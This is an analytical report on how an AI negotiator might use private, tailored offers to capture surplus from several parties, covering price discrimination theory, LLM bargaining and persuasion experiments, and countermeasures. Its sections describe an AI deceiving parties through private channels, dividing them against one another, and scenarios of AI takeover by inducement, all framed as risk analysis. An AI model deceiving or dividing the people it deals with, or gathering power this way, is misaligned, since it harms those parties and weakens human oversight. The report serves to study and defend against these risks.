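# Private tailored offers by a superhuman negotiator, and disclosure, most-favored-nation clauses and auditing as countermeasures

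## One negotiator and several parties: the setting and its terms

A developer who wants to buy every house on a street negotiates with each owner separately. A drug company does the same with national health services when it sets its prices. In both cases a single agent, the negotiator, makes offers to several people or organizations, the parties, and no party sees the offers made to the others. An AI system could be the negotiator. If it could estimate the worst terms each party would still accept, it could offer each one roughly those terms, keep the offers secret from the rest, and collect nearly all of the gains.

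This report's price example has three buyers, who value an item at 100, 70 and 40, and a seller whose supply costs nothing. If the seller knows these values, it charges the buyers 99, 69 and 39 respectively. All three buy, each gains 1 compared with not buying, and the seller gets 207 of the possible total gain of 210.

This report considers three countermeasures. A disclosure rule requires the negotiator to show its offers, the acceptances or its messages to the other parties or to the public. A most-favored-nation (MFN) clause promises a party terms at least as good as any other party gets. Auditing gives an outsider access to the negotiator's separate conversations.

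### The basic terms

Suppose a woman is negotiating to sell her car to a private buyer, and a dealer has already promised her 4,000 for it. The dealer's offer is her outside option, which is what she gets if she and the private buyer make no deal. Selling privately would take up a Saturday, which she values at 200, so she will not accept less than 4,200 from the buyer. That figure is her reservation value, the worst terms she would accept rather than walk away. The buyer would pay up to 5,200, so a deal would leave the two of them 1,000 better off in total than no deal. Economists call this gain the surplus, and a price between 4,200 and 5,200 determines how they split it.

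"Four thousand two hundred, cash, today, or I buy another one" is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which allows no counter-proposal and ends the talks if refused. If the seller believes it, she gets her reservation value and the buyer keeps the whole thousand. But the threat to buy another one has to be credible. A buyer who would ring back in an hour with 4,600 has not made such an offer, and a seller who guesses this will hold out for the higher price. The need for credibility is one reason to expect AI to matter in bargaining. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda concerned mostly with conflict among AI systems, lists the ability to make credible commitments among the things AI may change.

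When there are several parties, one party's acceptance can change what the others get, an effect called an externality. For example, when one of four housemates accepts a room elsewhere, the other three pay more rent. In the consent example, two parties each hold 10, and a negotiator gains 15 only if both sign a contract. A party that refuses while the other signs falls to 2. Each party's outside option therefore depends on the other's choice, and only the negotiator talks to both. This lets the negotiator divide and conquer, which means paying some parties well so that the rest, in a weaker position, accept little.

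### Tailored, private, false

People who complain about secret deals tend to conflate three properties of an offer. An offer is tailored if the negotiator bases it on an estimate of the recipient's reservation value. It is private if only the negotiator and the recipient can see it. The negotiator can also accompany it with false statements, for example about the goods or about what the other parties have done.

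Tailoring, privacy and deception can each occur without the other two. A museum that posts a lower price for students tailors its offer publicly and honestly. The tailoring is crude, because being a student is a rough guide to what a person will pay. An employer who gives all workers the same rise in separate sealed letters makes private offers without tailoring them. A shop that puts a "last one in stock" sign in its window when its storeroom is full deceives people, but it shows everyone the same sign and price.

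The choice of remedy depends on whether the concern is deception, secrecy or tailoring. The seller in the price example who quotes 99, 69 and 39 in three closed rooms need not lie to anybody, so a ban on deception would not change the result. Publishing the three prices would end the secrecy but would not in itself stop the seller from charging them. A rule requiring equal terms for all would address the tailoring but would not affect the sign in the shop window.

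Secrecy makes some lies much easier. A private channel carries messages that the other parties cannot read, so a party that hears a false statement about another party through one will find it hard to check. In the consent example, before either party has signed, the negotiator can tell each that the other already has. If both believe this and sign, neither will have seen anything that contradicts what it heard.

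### Two positions for the AI

The AI may bargain with the parties on behalf of one owner or for itself. For example, a retailer's purchasing system might haggle with two hundred suppliers, or an AI system with its own aims might want something people have.

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) models that last case with an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. The humans can then let a theft pass or punish it at a loss to themselves. If that loss is smaller than the loss from the theft, they will punish, so the AI foresees this and buys. Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish but lets the humans flee to a rival AI. This exit is an outside option in the sense above, and the AI takes less to keep people from leaving. He concludes that the worst outcome requires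 an AI that cares little about the future and that humans can neither punish nor leave.

The model treats humanity as a single player that compares the cost of punishing the AI with the loss from theft, so it doesn't cover a negotiator dealing with several parties. Each party would make that comparison for itself, and the AI could settle with some of them and leave the others to bear the whole cost of punishing it. Thompson's fairly hopeful conclusion might still hold with several parties, but we can't determine that from a model with a single human player.

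In the other position, the AI is a common agent, an intermediary that acts for several people at once, each of whom is its principal. Two siblings who ask the same assistant to settle who gets their parents' house are both principals, and they are also parties because the assistant takes offers to each of them. The assistant hardly has to infer anything, because each sibling tells it the lowest figure they would take so that it can do its job. The danger is that it could use one sibling's figure against them when it talks to the other. It is less obvious than with a seller who would end up with the surplus, since the assistant might favor one principal, or its operator might take a commission that depends on the terms.

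### The worry in writing about AI

A precursor of the worry appeared in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, only weeks after Norbert Wiener's book *Cybernetics* came out. It was an article on the book by Father Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar (Triclot 2010, *La machine à gouverner*) and a philosopher trained in mathematical logic (Futuribles, *DUBARLE Dominique*). *Règne machinal* (2021), from Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group of French critics of technology, reprints the full French text.

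Dubarle imagined a "machine à gouverner", a governing machine that would gather data on markets and opinion and work out the most favorable decision. He treated politics as a game in John von Neumann's mathematical sense, though one with incomplete rules. The machine would make the State the shrewdest player on each particular front and the only one that coordinated all of them. The State could then force any other player to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, just by playing the game and without violence from outside. In this account the State is the negotiator, with many parties and a very good estimate of their outside options, and the machine only supplies it with information and has no aims.

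Dubarle did not expect this soon. He wrote that people change how they play once they see the results, and cited what had just happened to the Gallup polls in Truman's election. He thought prediction would become stable only if most players either stayed unaware enough for the informed ones to exploit or were willing to leave matters to a few leaders.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a blog post by Kokotajlo (29 February 2020), considers an AI that itself profits from human divisions. Kokotajlo retells how three small European expeditions overcame far larger powers. He asks why the conquerors could turn the peoples they met against one another and end up ruling them all, when no local ruler did the same to the conquerors, who also quarreled among themselves. Cortés landed with about 500 men. At the final assault on the Aztec capital he had about 1,000 Spaniards and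 between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, whom the Spanish later betrayed. Kokotajlo imagines a parallel in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and the advisers somehow become the real rulers by the end. On his account, the AI would need about the same edge in cunning and experience over its opponents that the conquerors had over theirs, but it would not need to be able to talk anyone into anything.

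He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, and he attributes the conquerors' success at dividing others mostly to factors other than cunning. He also writes that the post's basic idea probably came from a comment by a user named JoshuaFox. The analogy to private tailored offers is loose, because Cortés had cannons and a captive emperor, and an alliance against a common enemy is quite different from a secret offer that demands as much as the recipient will accept.

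Inducements appear more explicitly in 2023. In a June interview about how an AI takeover might happen, Carl Shulman described one route in which an AI offers technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate, according to the summary in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In October, *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) presented a game-theoretic model that helps explain why people under a common threat benefit from uniting, and why dividing them benefits whatever threatens them. This is the general logic of the worry about private offers, but the paper applies it to infighting between people who prioritize AI's present harms and people who prioritize its future harms, not to a negotiation conducted by an AI.

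### What "superhuman" would mean

A negotiator could be superhuman in inference, memory, persuasion or the number of conversations it holds at once, and it could have some of these abilities without the others.

A negotiator with better inference can estimate each party's reservation value more closely. Clifton names the ability to model other agents as another thing that machine intelligence may change. Closer estimates would partly benefit the parties, because private information can prevent agreement. Clifton cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational states can end up at war because each has private information about its chances and a reason to misstate it. A negotiator that no party can bluff would miss fewer worthwhile deals, but it would also take more of the gain from each.

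Parallel conversations and perfect memory are less exotic, since they depend largely on computing power and record-keeping. A firm can put forty people on forty calls, but they then have to tell one another what they heard. A single system can use what one party has just said in its next message to another, and it can keep track of which story it told to whom.

A negotiator can use inference to learn a party's reservation value, and persuasion to change it. If the seller in the price example convinces the buyer with a value of 70 that the item is worth 85, the seller can charge 84.

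*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared AI and human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated the position again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and a neutral chat served as the baseline. AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

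When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Unconstrained, it wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across human and AI groups, that number tracked persuasive effect closely, more so than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could not tell when they were hearing false claims, which is a risk for anyone alone in a private channel with such a system. Their sense that a partner had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

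The fourth experiment is the closest to bargaining because it involved giving up money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

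These findings carry over to negotiation only in part. The conversations were in text and between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the people they tested. In the first three experiments the AI was instructed to supply information, so the results provide little evidence of how well it can read a person. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. This fading may matter less in a negotiation than in a political campaign, since a party that signs at the end of the conversation is still bound after its enthusiasm fades.

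The low stakes in the experiments seem a bigger problem. Participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and donors gave up at most a pound. Someone who could lose a house or a wage has more reason to resist, and can also insist on short messages and take time over each reply. The result for the slowed-down AI suggests that these limits might remove much of its advantage in persuasion, though the experiments did not test this in a negotiation.

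## How a negotiator infers what each party would accept

The seller in the price example knew what the item was worth to each buyer. Suppose instead that one of the three buyers walks in and the seller cannot tell which. The seller's prior, or starting estimate, is that values of 100, 70 and 40 are equally likely.

If buyers accept any price below their value, an offer of 99 succeeds one time in three and earns 33 on average. An offer of 69 succeeds two times in three and earns 46, and an offer of 39 always succeeds and earns 39. The seller therefore asks 69. In general, a negotiator does best with the price that maximizes its gain from a deal multiplied by the probability that the other side accepts. A seller's gain is price minus cost, and a buyer's gain is value minus price.

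### Learning from what a party says and does

Before the seller names a price, the buyer writes that money is tight. Suppose the seller knows from past conversations how often each kind of buyer writes this. To apply Bayes' rule, the seller multiplies the prior probability of each kind of buyer by the chance that such a buyer would send the message, then rescales the products to add up to one. These rescaled probabilities are called the posterior.

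| Buyer's value | Prior | Chance of writing that money is tight | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 70 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

With these new probabilities, an offer of 99 earns the seller 13 on average, 69 earns 32, and 39 still earns 39. One sentence has lowered the seller's best offer from 69 to 39, so a buyer with a value of 100 saves 30 by writing it.

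Buyers would notice this. If they all plead poverty equally often, the negotiator learns nothing from the message, so the posterior equals the prior and the price goes back to 69. The negotiator updates on refusals, counteroffers and delays in the same way, but buyers have more to lose by faking them. A buyer who stalls has to wait for the item, and one who refuses may not get it.

Outside data is even harder to fake. Suppose the seller finds that this buyer has a kind of purchase record shared by 70% of buyers with a value of 100, but only 20% of those with a value of 70 and 10% of those with a value of 40. With the same prior as before, the seller's best offer is now 99, which earns 69 on average, compared with 62 for an offer of 69. If the buyer then bluffs by writing that money is tight, and the message and the records are independent evidence, the best offer drops to 69, rather than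 to 39 as it did without the records.

### Screening by successive offers

A seller can also learn what a buyer would accept by making offers. It can start at 99, drop to 69 if the buyer refuses, and then to 39 if the buyer refuses again. Each refusal rules out the buyers who would have accepted that price, a process economists call screening. If every buyer accepts the first price below its value, the seller collects 207 from the three of them, the same amount it would have made if it had known their values.

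A buyer who foresees the lower prices has no reason to accept a higher one. The buyer with a value of 100 gains 1 by accepting 99, 31 by holding out for 69, and 61 by holding out for 39. If buyers lose nothing by waiting, all three wait for 39 and the seller gets 117 in total. The seller would have made 138 by asking 69 and never lowering the price.

Screening works only if the buyer loses something by waiting. Suppose each round of delay halves whatever the buyer would gain. The seller can then ask 76, 54 and 39 in turn. The buyer with a value of 100 gains 24 by accepting 76 at once, but would gain only 23, half of 46, by waiting for 54. The buyer with a value of 70 accepts 54 for the same reason. The seller collects 169 if it loses nothing by waiting.

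That proviso matters a lot, because if the talks have an even chance of collapsing after each refusal, the seller loses sales too, and its expected total is only about 113. It would do better to hold firm at 69, if buyers believed it would do so. An AI system running thousands of conversations at once can probably wait with less to lose than somebody who needs an answer by Friday, and this difference in patience makes screening profitable.

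### Whether language models screen

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) interprets haggling by language models as price discrimination of this kind. Five models bargained over 600 items from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Each model bought from and sold to every other model and a copy of itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each side knew only its own reservation value, and negotiations lasted at most ten rounds.

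OpenAI's o3 was the most successful seller. It opened at 3.04 times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then lowered its price faster than any of them. When a deal could benefit both sides, o3 closed 95.6% of the time and took 77.0% of the surplus in those deals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, kept only 24.3% of the surplus and still closed the fewest deals.

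The results show that o3 got different prices from different buyers, but not that it worked out what those buyers would pay. It took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% from a copy of itself. All the pairings bargained over the same listings, so these buyers differed in how hard they resisted, not in what the items were worth to them. A seller can open at three times its cost without estimating anything about the buyer, and the prompts had recommended aggressive opening offers to every model.

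As a buyer, o3 got some sellers to accept prices below their reservation values. When no price could suit both sides, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time.

A test of screening is more informative if theory supplies a correct answer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on the quantity and total payment in a supply contract. The buyer knew whether demand would be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. Liang and Xu compared the outcomes with an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule. In this equilibrium, when the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts the opening offer and a low-demand buyer makes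 a counteroffer, so the buyer's first reply reveals its demand.

As sellers, the models opened by proposing 60.5 units on average, almost exactly midway between the two demand levels, instead of a contract designed to separate high-demand from low-demand buyers. Negotiations in the main set of 2,160, where each model faced a copy of itself, took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium.

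The buyers also did little to hide high demand. A high-demand buyer has reason to imitate a low-demand one, because a seller who learns that demand is high will ask for more. Liang and Xu coded the models' reasoning and found such imitation in an average of 13.8% of high-demand buyers' turns. Imitation was least common when the buyers were impatient, although the theory predicts it should be most common then. A seller that screened properly would have found it fairly easy to infer these buyers' demand.

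### Knowing without gaining

A negotiator that has learned what a party wants still has to use that knowledge to get better terms. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this step on its own in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, color and warranty, 100 times in each condition. In some conditions, the researchers gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities and told it to use the list as leverage.

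By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of informed buyers' beliefs about the seller's main priorities were correct. Informed sellers reached that accuracy more slowly. But the list did not help a seller who had it. On a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is the best possible deal, the informed seller's score fell by 0.044 and the uninformed buyer's rose by 0.069. The seller's loss could be chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. A repeat with another model, DeepSeek-R1, gave almost the same gain for the buyer (0.070) and again none for the seller.

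The individual offers suggest this happened because sellers moved toward what they believed the buyer wanted without reliably getting anything they valued in return. Cosentino and colleagues also had both sides write down, before every offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. This made individual offers look more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient.

In 123 sales of a sedan, the final price was strongly related to the first price anyone named, but hardly at all to how important price was to either side. This is only a correlation, but Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025) set the opening price themselves in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*. When they lowered a seller's first price for a camera from $550 to $520, the average final price fell by between $5 and $15 for each of three older Gemini models acting as buyers. Against parties like these,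 a negotiator could gain from a high opening price before it had learned anything about them.

The car experiment may overstate how readily sellers concede. Its prompts told both sides that making a deal was important and that they should not let the perfect be the enemy of the good. Each side's reservation value was also the worst contract in its permitted range, so almost no permitted contract was worth refusing. A list of someone's priorities is also not an estimate of the least they would accept.

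### Told the odds, or told the answer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, come closer to that estimate. In their test, TERMS-Bench, a model haggles over a single price with a simulated counterpart whose reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden. The counterpart never accepts an offer worse than its reservation value. Its chance of accepting any other offer is higher when the offer is better, its urgency is greater or the deadline is closer. Because the researchers wrote these rules, they can calculate the exact posterior over the hidden traits after every round, and a reference policy that bargains nearly as well as the rules allow.

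Thirteen models each played 1,800 negotiations. When a deal was possible, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took 69.4% of the surplus, its successor Opus 4.7 took 66.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 60.6%. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini took 18.9%, about half the share taken by a simple program that conceded 30% of its remaining room at each offer. Opus 4.7 reached 72.9% of the reference policy's result, which implies that the reference policy took about 90% of the surplus.

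The models were poor at updating their beliefs about the counterpart. They reported these beliefs during the negotiation, and no frontier model's were more accurate overall after ten rounds than at the start. All thirteen also earned less, though sometimes only slightly, when the counterpart's wording carried real clues to its stance than when it carried hardly any. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models conceding too much to friendly messages and reacting badly to pressure.

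They then gave some models the information directly. Opus 4.7 closed 1% of the gap between its own result and the reference policy's when it received the exact posterior in every round, but did somewhat better than the reference policy when it was told the counterpart's true type. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either.

A leading model of early 2026 can now exploit a reservation value it is given, at least when price is the only term. It still gains almost nothing from a set of probabilities, which is what a negotiator normally has. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are the newest models in any of these studies, and both have successors, so the weakness with probabilities may already be smaller. It is unclear whether newer models would also do better than Qwen3-235B when negotiating ten terms.

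### What would make a negotiator stronger

Some of these weaknesses look easy to fix. The update in the table above takes a line or two of code, so a firm could have a language model read and write the messages while ordinary software computes the posterior and sets the price. The model's trouble with probabilities would then matter much less.

The software would still need to know how often a buyer with a value of 100 writes that money is tight. The reference policy in TERMS-Bench has such figures because the researchers wrote the simulated counterpart. With people, a negotiator would have to estimate them from past conversations, and a large operator would have many of these. Some people would also refuse a good offer because they expect a better one. The simulated counterpart sometimes refuses good offers too, but never to mislead, so nine tenths of the surplus is probably too high an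 estimate for negotiations with wary people.

A more capable model doesn't always get a larger share of the surplus. Liang and Xu found that the stronger of two OpenAI models did better in both roles. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35.2% of the surplus, and when GPT-5.2 bought from GPT-5-mini, it got 52.3%. But Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% when it sold to the flagships of the other two companies. All nine models also tended toward even splits. When the buyer was impatient and the seller was patient, buyers got 40.2% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in equilibrium.

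Habits like this can change with training. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the smaller model raised its share of the surplus from 32.5% to 60.6%, while its deal rate fell by only about ten percentage points, so it earned much more overall. The larger model bargained too hard, and its deal rate as a seller fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Even at 68%, the highest share of surplus reported for any price range, it would have earned less overall than before.

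A second training stage used reinforcement learning to reward the models for their share of the surplus in closed deals, with no reward for walking away. This brought the larger model's deal rate back to 99.0% and its share back to 40.2%, almost where it had started. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a loss, and they propose an explicit penalty for deals below the reservation value.

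## How tailored offers move surplus to the negotiator

The price example shows the effect of tailoring alone, because no buyer's purchase affects the other two and the seller has enough stock for all three. From here on, we assume that a buyer accepts a price exactly equal to its value, so each buyer no longer keeps the surplus of 1 it had in the earlier figures.

### One price or three

A seller who must charge everyone the same price still does best by selling to the two buyers who value the item most. The best single price is now 70, which brings in 140. The buyer with a value of 100 keeps a surplus of 30, the buyer with a value of 70 keeps none, and the buyer with a value of 40 does not buy. Supplying that last buyer would have cost nothing, so 40 of the possible surplus of 210 is lost.

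With perfect tailoring, the seller charges 100, 70 and 40 and collects all 210, which is 70 more than before. Of that gain, 40 comes from the extra sale and 30 comes from the buyer with a value of 100, who used to keep it. The third buyer now has the item but paid exactly what it is worth to them, and so gains nothing either.

Suppose the seller asks each buyer for 90% of their estimated value. If the estimates are right, the prices are 90, 63 and 36, so the seller gets 189 and the buyers keep 21. Together the buyers keep 9 less than under the single price, but two of the three are better off. The buyer with a value of 100 is worse off, keeping 10 instead of 30.

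Now suppose the seller thinks the middle buyer's value is 80. It asks for 72, the buyer refuses, and the seller makes 126, which is less than it would have made by asking everyone for 70.

| Prices asked | Seller gets | Buyers keep | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 from everyone | 140 | 30 | 40 |
| 100, 70, 40 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| 90, 63, 36 | 189 | 21 | 0 |
| 90, 72, 36 (middle buyer refuses) | 126 | 14 | 70 |

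The seller loses much more by overestimating a buyer's value than by underestimating it. If it underestimates the middle buyer's value by 10, it loses 9. If it overestimates by 10, it loses the whole 63, unless it can come back with a lower offer. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argues that many stores price below their best guess to leave a cushion. That is plausible, but the cushion only has to be as big as the likely error. A seller whose estimates were never more than 2% too high could safely ask for 98% of them. If the estimates were exact, the three buyers would keep about 4 between them.

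### When information helps buyers

Most sellers know something about their customers but not exactly what each would pay. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) works out how a single seller and its buyers could divide the surplus for everything the seller might know about them. It models the seller's information as a sorting of buyers into groups. The seller knows how many buyers in a group place each value on the good, but not which buyers they are, so it charges the whole group the most profitable price.

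For any split of the surplus within three limits, some way of grouping the buyers produces it, provided there are enough buyers to divide finely. Buyers get at least zero, because they can refuse to buy. The seller earns at least as much as it would from the best single price, because it can ignore the groups and charge everyone that price. Together, the buyers and the seller get at most the whole surplus. In the price example, these limits are 0, 140 and 210.

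Even with three buyers, the outcome depends heavily on which fact the seller learns. If it learns only which buyer has a value of 40, it charges that buyer 40 and the others 70. It gets 180, and the buyers keep the same 30 as under a single price. If it learns only which buyer has a value of 70, it charges that buyer 70 and must set one price for the other two. Asking 100 earns more than selling to both at 40, so the seller gets 170 in total and the buyers keep nothing.

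For buyers to gain as a group, there have to be more of them. Take nine buyers, three at each value. The best single price is still 70, which gives the seller 420 and the buyers 90. Now sort them as follows:

- Group A has three buyers with a value of 40, two with a value of 70 and one with a value of 100. A price of 40 earns 240 here, compared with 210 at a price of 70 and 100 at a price of 100.
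- Group B has one buyer with a value of 70 and two with a value of 100. A price of 70 earns 210, compared with 200 at a price of 100.

The seller charges group A 40 and group B 70, and gets 450. The buyers keep 180, twice as much as before. This works because group A has enough low-value buyers alongside the high-value ones that a low price is the most profitable. Moving one more buyer with a value of 100 into group A would bring the seller back down to 420 and the buyers up to 210, the most they can get. The seller would then earn the same from group A at 40 as at 70, so the buyers would get 210 only if it chose 40.

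No seller would sort its buyers this way if it could do better. In the 2013 working version of the paper, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris imagine an internet company with a lot of data about consumers, which releases information to sellers in whatever form leaves consumers best off. They also point out that buyers would still have a reason to hide their values, even from a company trying to help them. In the groups above, for example, two buyers with a value of 70 pay 40, while a third pays 70.

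A negotiator that can learn more on its own will split the groups further, because extra information never lowers its best possible profit when buyers can only accept or refuse. If it learns every buyer's value, buyers are again left with no surplus. So under the theorem, buyers can hope to keep some surplus only if someone else controls what the negotiator knows. That may be hard to arrange when AI systems do the shopping. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) points out that customers have to describe themselves to a shopping agent for it to be useful, and that this description is commercially valuable to sellers.

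Information also can't help buyers as a group if the best single price already serves everybody, since there is no lost surplus to recover. *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown* (Tekdir, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for a regulator who knows the range of values but not how many buyers hold each. If values can lie anywhere between 0 and 100, buyers can keep at most about 37 each on average (100 divided by *e*, roughly 2.718). The market that reaches this maximum needs no grouping, because every price from 37 to 100 earns the seller the same amount and the seller loses nothing by charging 37.

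The 2015 theorem still appears to hold. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) gives counterexamples only to a secondary proposition in the 2015 paper, about groups that each face one fixed price of their own.

### Personalized prices at ZipRecruiter

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022), Dubé and Misra tested tailored prices with ZipRecruiter, which charges employers a monthly fee to find job applicants. In the late summer of 2015, 7,867 prospective customers saw a randomly chosen price between $19 and $399, compared with the standard $99. Each had first answered questions about its business and the job it wanted to fill, and Dubé and Misra used these answers to estimate how each kind of customer responded to price.

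They estimated that the most profitable single price was $327, more than three times what the company had been charging. Personalized prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. Compared with charging everyone $327, personalized pricing raised expected profit by 19% and cut consumer surplus, the total that customers keep, by 25%. Still, 63% of customers would have seen a price below $327. Smaller firms and those hiring part-time staff were the most likely to gain, at the expense of larger firms that offered full-time jobs with good benefits. This resembles the price example with offers at 90%, where most buyers gain but the one who values the item most loses more than the others gain.

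The figure of 63% depends heavily on the price used for comparison. All the personalized prices in the model were higher than the $99 ZipRecruiter was charging, so nobody would have paid less than before. Dubé and Misra reasonably use $327, because a maturing company would eventually discover that it could charge more. But ZipRecruiter chose $249. It also wanted no personalized price above $499, and this cap made a big difference. Capped personalized prices raised profit by 8% and cut consumer surplus by only 2% compared with a single price of $327, but they cut consumer surplus by 11% compared with $249.

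These are predictions from a model, and about a quarter of the uncapped prices were higher than any the company had tested. A second experiment that autumn provides firmer evidence on profit. The company randomly offered 5,315 small firms a price of $99, $249 or a personalized price of up to $499. Revenue per prospective customer was $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalized prices, a difference of about 10% that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). About 15% of firms subscribed in each of these two groups, so tailoring did not produce more deals here.

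Dubé and Misra also checked whether customers would have been better off if the company had used less information. They sorted their data into six kinds, such as the state where the job was and the benefits it offered, and simulated 62 combinations. None left customers with as much in total as the best single price did, although Bergemann, Brooks and Morris had proved that some way of grouping customers could leave them with more. Using less data was sometimes worse for customers than using all six kinds, so a rule that simply limits how much data a company may use could leave them worse off.

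Even with all six kinds of data, the company would have earned only 30% of what perfect tailoring would bring. A questionnaire can't capture everything that makes one firm willing to pay more than another. A negotiator that learned the rest in conversation could take much more.

### A gap in skill that people did not notice

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents negotiated over employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee got a $100 budget and an agent that traded for them in a shared Slack channel without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one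 of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus sold a given item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are fairly large given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. These estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they might overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

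Participants then saw the results of all four runs, without knowing which models had represented them, and rated the deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly change prices.

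Project Deal measures a gap in skill between agents that each worked for one person. It didn't test a single agent that deals secretly with everyone and bases each offer on an estimate of what the recipient will accept. The participants were also colleagues trading household items, and most had little reason to study a difference of a few dollars. Still, if people can't tell a good deal from a bad one when they can compare four sets of results, someone who sees only their own offer is unlikely to do better.

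Training a model for a specific task can also create such a gap. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a seller agent trained this way captured more of the available margin than GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which closed many deals but conceded too much.

### Outside options and rivals

However well a negotiator understands a party, it can't push that party below its outside option. Suppose a second seller offers the same item to anyone for 50. The first seller still knows that one buyer values the item at 100, but if it asks 51, that buyer will go elsewhere. Its best tailored prices are now 50, 50 and 40, assuming buyers stay when the prices are equal. It gets 140 instead of 210, and the buyers keep 70 instead of nothing. The buyer who values the item at 40 doesn't benefit from the rival's offer, because 50 is more than that buyer would pay.

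If the rival can also tailor its prices, the two sellers compete separately for each buyer. If their items are identical and cost nothing to supply, the sellers would undercut each other until the price was close to zero, and the buyers would keep nearly all of the 210. If the items differ, a buyer keeps roughly what the second-best seller could offer. For example, a buyer who values one item at 100 and the other at 80 would pay about 20 for the better one, because the other seller would give its item away rather than lose the sale. Good estimates on both sides can therefore help buyers a great deal. Dubé and Misra did not study competition, but they note that personalized prices could intensify or weaken it.

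This protection depends on the buyer's access to the rival. If reaching the second seller takes time and trouble that the buyer values at 15, the first can charge 65. If the buyer doesn't know that the second seller exists, the first can charge 100. The rival also offers no protection if the two sellers' AI systems have learned not to undercut each other.

The negotiator has outside options as well. Suppose it has only one item left and would split any surplus evenly with the buyer who values the item at 100. With no other buyer, the price would be 50. If the negotiator could instead sell the item for 70 to the buyer who values it at 70, only 30 would be left to split, and the price would rise to 85. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) concerns a seller in this position, which talks to several buyers through separate sealed channels. The seller has to balance looking for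 the buyer with the highest value against pressing one buyer for a better price.

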